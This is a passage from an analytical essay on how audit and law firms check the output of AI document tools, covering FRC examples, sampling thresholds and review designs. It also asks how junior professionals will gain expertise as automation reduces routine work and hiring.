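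Another reason for doubt is that it may be easy to show that a task is preparatory but much harder to show that it involves no judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) separates the stage of a task from the kind of thinking it requires. It places the question of whether a manager's email is credible evidence of new financing in the data-gathering stage, yet treats it as a matter for human evaluation. When two people classified 20 invented cases, they agreed about the stage in all 20, but agreed that a case was clearly information handling or clearly evaluation in only 12.

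The wording of Article 6(3) allows a sensible reading. One sentence exempts a system only if it poses no significant risk, and the next exempts any system that meets one of the four conditions. If the authorities focus on whether a tool materially influences the outcome, a search tool that selects which documents a judge sees would have difficulty qualifying. If they treat a preparatory purpose as enough, the Act will exempt some of the tools whose mistakes are hardest to notice.

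### Why the FRC checks two tools differently

The FRC's two worked examples show how a firm might decide case by case. Each describes a hypothetical firm's choices, which the FRC says may not be the best or only approach.

| | Summary of board minutes | Selection of revenue contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the output | Helps the auditor to focus her reading and assess risks | Determines which contracts she tests |
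| Her check of the output | Reads the minutes herself | Asks whether the selection fits what she knows of the company |
| Role of earlier testing | Finds common errors, with some tolerance because she will read the source | Shows how well the tool is likely to perform, because nobody rechecks each contract |
| Later work | Other procedures to assess risk | Detailed tests of the selected contracts, and possibly other tests of revenue |

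The auditor must read every set of minutes behind a summary but can accept a classification, even though the summary only guides her attention and the classification determines her evidence. Prior testing explains part of the difference. The firm considered building a more complex summary tool that might not have needed such a full review. It was too uncertain whether current models would be consistent enough, and it decided that having auditors read the minutes was the more efficient way to gain confidence. This judgement could change as models improve.

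The contract tool has a narrower task, so the firm can test it more precisely. Specialists check separately how well the tool extracts terms, how well it evaluates them, and whether the weights and threshold make sense. The test contracts include some with unusual terminology and some that are deliberately ambiguous. Since nobody will recheck each contract during a real audit, the firm treats the test results as a good guide to how the tool will perform in use. That is reasonable only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test.

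The two outputs also have different uses. A summary can mislead an auditor about what is happening at a company, and her first impression may affect every test she plans. If something in the summary affects her risk assessment or conflicts with what she knew, the firm requires her to examine the cited passages in more detail. The contract tool only has to produce a better sample than the alternatives. The FRC accepts that an auditor may tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts.

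Later audit work also provides some protection. An auditor who tests a wrongly selected contract will discover that it is harmless and lose an hour. But she won't test a risky contract that the tool rejected, so her later work catches wrong selections much better than wrong rejections. In the FRC's example, she has to infer from the selected contracts whether something has gone wrong with the rest. NFRA's staff offer a better safeguard, which is to test "low risk" classifications periodically rather than just accept them.

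The time checking takes also matters. An auditor can read a year's minutes in a reasonable time, but if she had to read a thousand contracts to check the tool's selection, the tool would save her no time.

The FRC made a similar choice for its own website when it used an AI tool to convert the guidance from a PDF into a web page and nobody checked the result. The page carries a warning about possible errors and omissions and directs readers to the PDF as the official version. Leaving the page unchecked is sensible because it is only a convenient copy, but it would need checking if no other version existed.

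### Are four more contracts worth 130 hours?

Suppose a client has 1,000 sales contracts, 50 of which carry a high risk of misstated revenue. The audit firm can set its tool's threshold at one of two levels, and each contract the tool selects takes an hour to test.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts selected | 120 | 250 |
| High-risk contracts caught | 45 | 49 |
| High-risk contracts missed | 5 | 1 |
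| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| Hours of testing | 120 | 250 |

The higher threshold catches 45 of the 50 high-risk contracts, whereas a random sample of 120 contracts would include only about six. The lower threshold catches four more and takes 130 more hours of testing. That is an average of 32 and a half hours for each extra high-risk contract, compared with 2 hours 40 minutes for each of the first 45. At the rates in the £11,000 example, the additional work costs £6,500 if juniors do it and £26,000 if seniors do.

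A firm might try to settle the question with a formula:

extra finds × chance that each is misstated × harm from missing it > extra hours × hourly cost

The tool can help estimate the first term, and the right-hand side is easy to calculate. The other two terms depend on the client and on the people who use its accounts. A high-risk contract may still be recorded correctly. The harm from a missed error falls mostly on investors and lenders, while the firm pays for the hours spent checking.

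If, for instance, the client sells small subscriptions and no contract is worth more than £20,000, the five contracts missed at the higher threshold would total at most £100,000. If the auditor has judged that only errors above £500,000 would matter to readers of the accounts, those five could not cause a material misstatement by themselves, and the extra 130 hours would be hard to justify.

A construction company might have a few contracts worth £8 million each, and missing one could make the audit opinion wrong. The auditor could keep the higher threshold and also test every contract worth more than £500,000, whatever its score. If there were 30 of these and the tool had already selected 20, the extra work would take 10 hours, compared with 130 if she lowered the threshold for every contract.

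But size isn't always the right criterion. If a sales director had hidden a right of return in a £20,000 contract, the auditor would have to ask what else he had hidden. She might use the 130 hours to ask customers to confirm their terms, or to examine goods returned after the year end. Either check could reveal a side letter kept outside the contracts folder, which the tool would miss at any threshold.

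In a real audit, nobody would know that there were 50 high-risk contracts. The firm would have to estimate recall from test files that specialists had already classified, then judge whether this client was similar. In the FRC's example, central specialists choose the threshold because they know how reliable each sign of risk is, but the auditor may know more about which missed contracts would matter. It would make sense for the firm to set a default threshold centrally and let her add contracts to the selection, with a record of her reasons.

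### Other ways to design the review

A professional could record her own view before she sees the tool's output. The FRC suggests this for some reviews. An auditor could list the risks she expects at a company, then compare her list with the tool's. Huang and colleagues propose a full procedure for accounting judgements. The accountant records an independent estimate, sees the AI's answer with links to its sources, verifies the evidence and reasoning, and documents her conclusion and her reasons for accepting or rejecting the answer.

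They haven't tested the procedure on accountants, and they warn that a person's first mistake can itself become an anchor. Experiments in other settings give mixed support. Shoppers who read the reviews first were less influenced by an AI summary than those who began with the summary. But the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the doctors in the dermatology experiment answered before they saw any advice, and some still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment shows whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first.

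Recording a view first lets the firm see when people change their minds and whether they were right to do so. But it takes time, and an auditor who forms a complete view of 1,000 contracts has already done the work the tool was meant to do. The method is better suited to a few important questions, such as which exit rights a lawyer expects to find in a supply agreement.

Sampling the items a tool rejected is the most direct check on omissions. It revealed that the lawyers using STAIRS had found only about a fifth of the relevant documents. It works less well within a single audit. If the auditor in the threshold example spent her 130 hours on a random sample of the 880 rejected contracts, she would have about a 45% chance of missing all five high-risk ones.

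A firm that uses the same tool across its audits can pool its samples. If auditors tested 20 rejected contracts on each of 100 similar audits, the firm would have a sample of 2,000. At the miss rate in the example, it would expect to find about 11 high-risk contracts, enough for specialists to look for a pattern in the tool's misses. Each audit would need 20 extra hours.

A tool can also refer uncertain cases to a person. The FRC's contract tool does this, and the firm gives auditors criteria for resolving those cases. In the document-review test by Keeling and colleagues, the number of responsive documents missed would have fallen from 90 to 12 if lawyers had read the 384 documents that the tool marked as borderline or as errors.

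Referral won't catch those 12, and a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Williams cites research on legal questions in which confidence and accuracy often didn't match. The benefit of referral also depends on who reviews the case. Jain and colleagues improved on an AI model's accuracy by having several people rate each sentence for which its confidence was low, but the juniors in Choi and Xie's study were more likely than seniors to accept suggestions marked as uncertain. A firm that sends every uncertain case to its juniors may therefore get little benefit.

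The FRC also suggests using a second model as a critic. A different model may have different biases, and even the same model can review its earlier answer with new priorities. The system can then revise the answer, reject it or refer it to a person. Early experiments found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws. But most of the other evidence comes from tests without human reviewers, and in those tests models often overlooked omissions and raised false alarms.

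A reviewer who sees too many false warnings could start to ignore the true ones. A critic would probably be more useful with a specific task than with a general instruction to find mistakes. For example, it could search all the client's files for any right to return goods and report the passages without giving a verdict. Researchers would still need to test whether auditors who received those passages reached better conclusions.

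With any of these designs, a firm should measure whether its reviewers catch errors. According to Williams, appropriate reliance on a tool consists of two measurable rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A firm could estimate both by planting known errors in some of the files its staff review, then correcting them before anyone relies on the work. Beck and colleagues used this method with emissions figures. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may be more careful than usual, but the firm would benefit from that care while it lasted. The firm should also leave an important document out of some of the tool's results, because a test with only wrong digits and false citations would not show whether reviewers notice what is missing.

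## How will future supervisors gain their expertise?

A reviewer can notice a missing document only if she knows what a complete file contains. Many of today's auditors and lawyers learned this as juniors, when they put the files together themselves. The worry about the next generation has five steps:

1. Juniors learned to judge evidence partly by gathering and sorting documents.
2. Document tools now do much of that work.
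3. Firms will therefore hire fewer juniors, or give them less of the work that taught them.
4. Nothing else will teach the same skills.
5. So fewer people will acquire the expertise that oversight needs.

KPMG's agents already gather data and write first drafts, so there is little doubt about the tools' role, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

### What routine work taught

Economists use the term tacit knowledge for practical skill that people can't fully write down. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives an example from investment banking. Filling in a financial model is a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and noticing anomalies the procedure missed take judgement. Ide argues that juniors absorb this judgement by doing routine tasks beside an expert and watching what she does with the results.

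Some evidence for this comes from software engineering. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a study by Emanuel and colleagues, who found that engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code, with the largest gains among younger and newer staff. The study shows the value of sitting near experienced people, but not that the routine task itself taught anything.

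Surgery is a closer parallel, because a machine took over the junior's part of the job. Matt Beane, who studies workplace technology, argues in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* that such machines disrupt apprenticeship. In a 2019 study of surgical robots, he found that a senior surgeon could control the robot with little help, so trainees who would once have assisted throughout an operation spent much of it watching. A junior auditor who receives a finished summary of the board minutes is in a similar position.

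But juniors did some routine work only in exchange for training, not because the work itself taught them anything. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) puts a junior lawyer's paperwork in this category, along with an intern's coffee orders and a trainee chef's oyster preparation. The 200th standard lease probably taught a junior much less than the first ten. Still, people may need to read a lot of ordinary contracts before they notice that "walk away" is odd wording for a termination clause. The economic models assume how much routine work teaches instead of measuring it. Ide's main model treats every routine task as equally instructive, and an extension lets some tasks teach nothing.

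If juniors learned by sorting documents, they need another way to practise. If that work instead paid for their training, they can learn without it, but somebody else has to fund the training.

### How juniors pay for their training

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* how law firms have funded the training of new associates. A firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered her salary and gave the firm a return on training her. She accepted lower pay at first in exchange for the skills. If a tool reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for her training.

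Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The junior can't afford to buy her training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so she works in exchange for it. AI makes a beginner less valuable by doing the simplest tasks almost free, but it also makes a fully trained person more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and firms more to gain from them. In the model, training is certain to remain at least as profitable as before if a trained person produces more than *e* times (about 2.72 times) as much as a novice who barely outperforms the AI.

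A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid for *T* years, can leave at any time with what she has learned, and will produce *K* a year once trained. With a discount rate of *r*, she stays only while finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving. The senior therefore can't teach her everything at once. If he teaches as quickly as he can without losing her, she starts at an output of *K*e^(−*rT*) a year, and the present value of her work to him is:

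value to the senior = *T* × *K* × e^(−*rT*)

This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, so the junior starts at *K*/*e*, or about 37% of a trained person's output. An AI level below that does not affect the bargain, because she already starts above it. If the AI's level is higher, the senior has less knowledge to sell and the training gets shorter. The table uses invented figures, with a trained person's output of £200,000 a year and a discount rate of 20%, and assumes that work below the AI's level has no value.

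| Output of the AI alone | Trained output ÷ AI output | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60,000 | 3.3 | 5 years | £368,000 |
| £120,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | £306,000 |
| £180,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 years | £95,000 |

If hiring and teaching a junior cost £150,000, the senior would still train her in the second case but not in the third. So a ratio below *e* doesn't end training by itself. A better tool could also restore training in the third case. If it raised a trained person's output to £600,000, the ratio would be 3.3 again and training would last five years.

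A firm could not use the threshold directly, because real trainees in law and audit earn a salary, and some qualify under contracts that make it costly to leave. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could compare the work of its trained staff using AI with the work of the AI alone. For document work, that comparison should include the errors a trained person catches, which few firms measure.

### A firm that gains now and lacks seniors later

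Suppose an audit firm hires ten juniors a year. After five years, two of the ten become seniors and the others leave. Seniors stay for ten years, so the firm has 50 juniors and 20 seniors. Each senior brings in £100,000 a year more than she costs. Juniors used to cover their own costs, but now that the firm has a document tool, each costs £20,000 a year more than her work is worth. The firm cuts its intake to five, which will produce one new senior a year.

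| Year | Juniors | Seniors | Saved on juniors | Lost from missing seniors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | £100,000 | £0 | +£100,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | £500,000 | £0 | +£500,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | £500,000 | £500,000 | £0 |
| 15 | 25 | 10 | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | −£500,000 |

For nine years the firm makes more money than it would have with the larger intake. Its accumulated gain lasts until year 17, and from then on the firm is £500,000 a year worse off. A managing partner who retires in year 10 never sees a loss. The firm could reverse the cut in year 6, when the number of seniors first falls, but it wouldn't get the first extra senior until year 11.

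The case assumes that the firm still needs 20 seniors. The smaller intake would be correct if the tool allowed ten seniors to do the same work, but that seems unlikely if they also have to check the tool's output.

A firm could also try to hire the missing seniors from a rival. In the example, training one senior costs £500,000, because the firm must employ five juniors for five years at a loss of £20,000 each per year. That senior then brings in £1 million over ten years. If there is an even chance that a rival hires her as soon as she qualifies, the firm will on average only recover its £500,000. If the chance is any higher, the firm does better to stop training and recruit from firms that still train juniors. Once enough firms do this, few trained people are left to recruit.

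The economist Gary Becker described this problem long before AI. Silicon Continent explains that firms used to tolerate the risk of trained juniors leaving because juniors did valuable work while they learned. When that work covers the cost of training them, a firm that loses a new senior loses a good employee but not £500,000 in training costs.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more optimistic about the long run. In their model, AI that makes workers more productive leads firms to freeze junior hiring, but the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. If the change is large, firms swing between too many seniors and too few before they settle. Juniors who start their careers during a freeze become a "lost cohort", and those who follow benefit from the shortage. The ratio falls permanently only if AI makes juniors learn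 faster. The paper also finds that a disrupted supply of juniors does more damage when seniors promoted from within are more productive than outsiders. This partly applies to audit, because an outsider doesn't know the client.

Ide shows that the next generation could learn less even if firms hired as many juniors as before. Suppose the 25 best audit partners in a city each train four juniors. A tool takes over half of the juniors' work, so each partner now needs only two, and the other 50 juniors go to 25 weaker partners. Output rises immediately because more partners have staff, but half of the next generation now learns from the weaker partners. This wouldn't happen if the tool let the best partners run twice as many audits, since they would still need four juniors each. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on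 how technology changes who trains whom.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The main evidence from auditing goes against the worry that AI will reduce junior jobs. Law and Shen (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, compared American audit offices that had hired AI staff with offices that had not yet done so. Auditor jobs rose by 4.3% at the offices with AI staff, mainly at junior and mid levels. Offices that expect to grow may hire both AI staff and auditors, which would explain part of the increase. The research also began before language models were used in auditing. Older software may have created work for juniors by flagging unusual transactions for them to follow up, whereas current tools can also read the supporting contracts.

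Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no similar decline. Junior employment fell mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors, as dismissals did not increase.

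The same study looked at job advertisements for evidence of what the remaining juniors do. Adopters increasingly dropped from junior posts the tasks that AI could do, but they did not measurably move senior tasks into those posts. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that juniors will simply start on harder work.

The fall came soon after ChatGPT's release, when the tools could do much less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If those firms expected too much, they may start hiring again. The method also misses firms whose staff use AI but that have not hired anyone specifically to work with it.

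*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in the payroll records of millions of American workers, supplied by the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

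Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive, and there is good reason for caution. When they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to research in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in 2022 but before ChatGPT came out.

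Lambert and Schindler propose a different cause. Jobs that AI can do are largely jobs that people can do from home, and remote juniors are harder to supervise and slower to learn. Using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, they found that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in junior hiring when tested alone. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

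Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test as closely as they could on their payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, though the two teams also defined "junior" differently. For now, it is reasonable to accept that junior hiring has weakened in many office jobs, but how much of the fall AI caused remains an open question. A fall caused by either AI or remote work would reduce the supply of future specialists, but one caused by remote work would be easier to fix.

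There is less evidence on graduate recruitment at the largest audit firms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026), a commentary, reports that KPMG was cutting roughly 10% of its American audit partners and asserts that graduate hiring is "being switched off". The partner cuts are not evidence about graduate hiring, and a firm can also hire fewer graduates because clients are paying lower fees or fewer staff are leaving. To attribute a decline to document tools, a researcher would want to compare each firm's graduate intake by year with how much of its junior work the tools had taken over.

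### Does AI help weaken skill?

Even if firms keep hiring, juniors who always work with a tool may learn less. The best-known evidence of skill loss concerns experienced doctors. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

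The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Searching a moving image is also quicker and more visual than reading a contract. The study is most relevant to a senior who gets used to a tool that highlights risky clauses and then has to read a file without it, but it can't show what happens to someone who never had the skill.

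In a randomised experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. Friebel and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI can act as a "crutch". They also cite research showing that AI can help workers gain experience faster in a supported setting, so the harm isn't inevitable.

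Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who let the assistant write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

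These experiments support the limited claim that a junior who asks a tool for the termination clauses and pastes them into a memo will probably remember less about the contract than one who found them herself. But they tested people soon after they had practised and on the same material, whereas a junior builds judgement over hundreds of files. The later trial with law students is more relevant and more reassuring, since Law360 reported no harm to their reasoning, but it did not follow them into legal practice.

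### Other ways to train specialists

The most direct response is to have juniors do some files without the tool. The results from colonoscopy and school maths make this plausible, but neither study tested whether regular unaided practice prevents the loss. If a firm already has people read a sample of the contracts its tool rejected, juniors could read them first, and a specialist could then review the same contracts and discuss what the juniors had overlooked. This would give the juniors practice and help the firm learn what its tool misses.

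Simulated files could give quicker feedback than real ones. An auditor who misses a side letter may not find out for months, if ever, but a trainer can remove the letter from a completed file and tell the junior the same afternoon whether they noticed it was missing. A junior could also work on ten rare problems in a week instead of waiting years for them. Specialists would have to choose the files and agree on the answers, and a simulated file can't easily reproduce a sales director who avoids a question. Surgeons and pilots train on simulators, which is a reason to try the idea but isn't evidence that it would teach someone to notice a missing document.

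Some firms may prefer to have juniors review the tool's output, since the work is useful and needs no special files. Without close supervision, this is a poor way to learn, because juniors are more likely than seniors to accept uncertain suggestions. A junior who approves a wrong answer and gets no feedback may become more confident in it. She would learn more if she recorded her own conclusion first and a senior then went through the differences with her. That takes senior time, and an ordinary efficiency target would discourage it.

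Changing the tool's design has better experimental support. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutoring version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of simply giving the answer. Students who used it improved even more in practice, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had used no AI, so the hints removed the harm without adding lasting skill. A document tool for trainees could work the same way. It could show the passages about price talks, prompt the junior to work out what would happen if the talks failed, and show its own answer only after she has written hers.

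Some evidence also supports time together in the office. Lambert and Schindler cite an experiment by Aksoy and colleagues in which working in the office one day a month, rather than fully remotely, raised productivity and increased communication between workers and their managers. The experiment did not measure professional judgement, but one office day a month is a small change for a firm whose juniors seldom see a senior at work.

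None of this pays for the training. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could accept lower pay for longer after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants and loans, but notes that both options are costly. Silicon Continent proposes that competitors share the cost through industry-wide schemes. It cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, but Silicon Continent does not report whether the refunds produced more experts. In the audit firm example, a grant of £10,000 a year for each junior would cut the cost of training a senior from £500,000 to £250,000. Training would then pay for itself as long as the firm kept more than one in four new seniors.

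Garicano and Rayo want universities to train students well enough to add something to the AI's work from their first day on the job. Universities can teach revenue recognition and show students how document tools fail. It is more doubtful that a classroom can replace three years with real clients, because much of what an auditor knows about a client never appears in a textbook.

A large audit firm could test several of these methods on one year's intake. It could randomly assign new juniors to use the tool on every file, to do one file in ten without it, or to add a simulated file each week. After a year, each junior would examine the same unfamiliar file without the tool, and specialists who didn't know the junior's group would record whether she asked for the missing document. The firm would do well to start while it still employs seniors who learned without the tool, because it needs them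 to decide what a complete file should contain.
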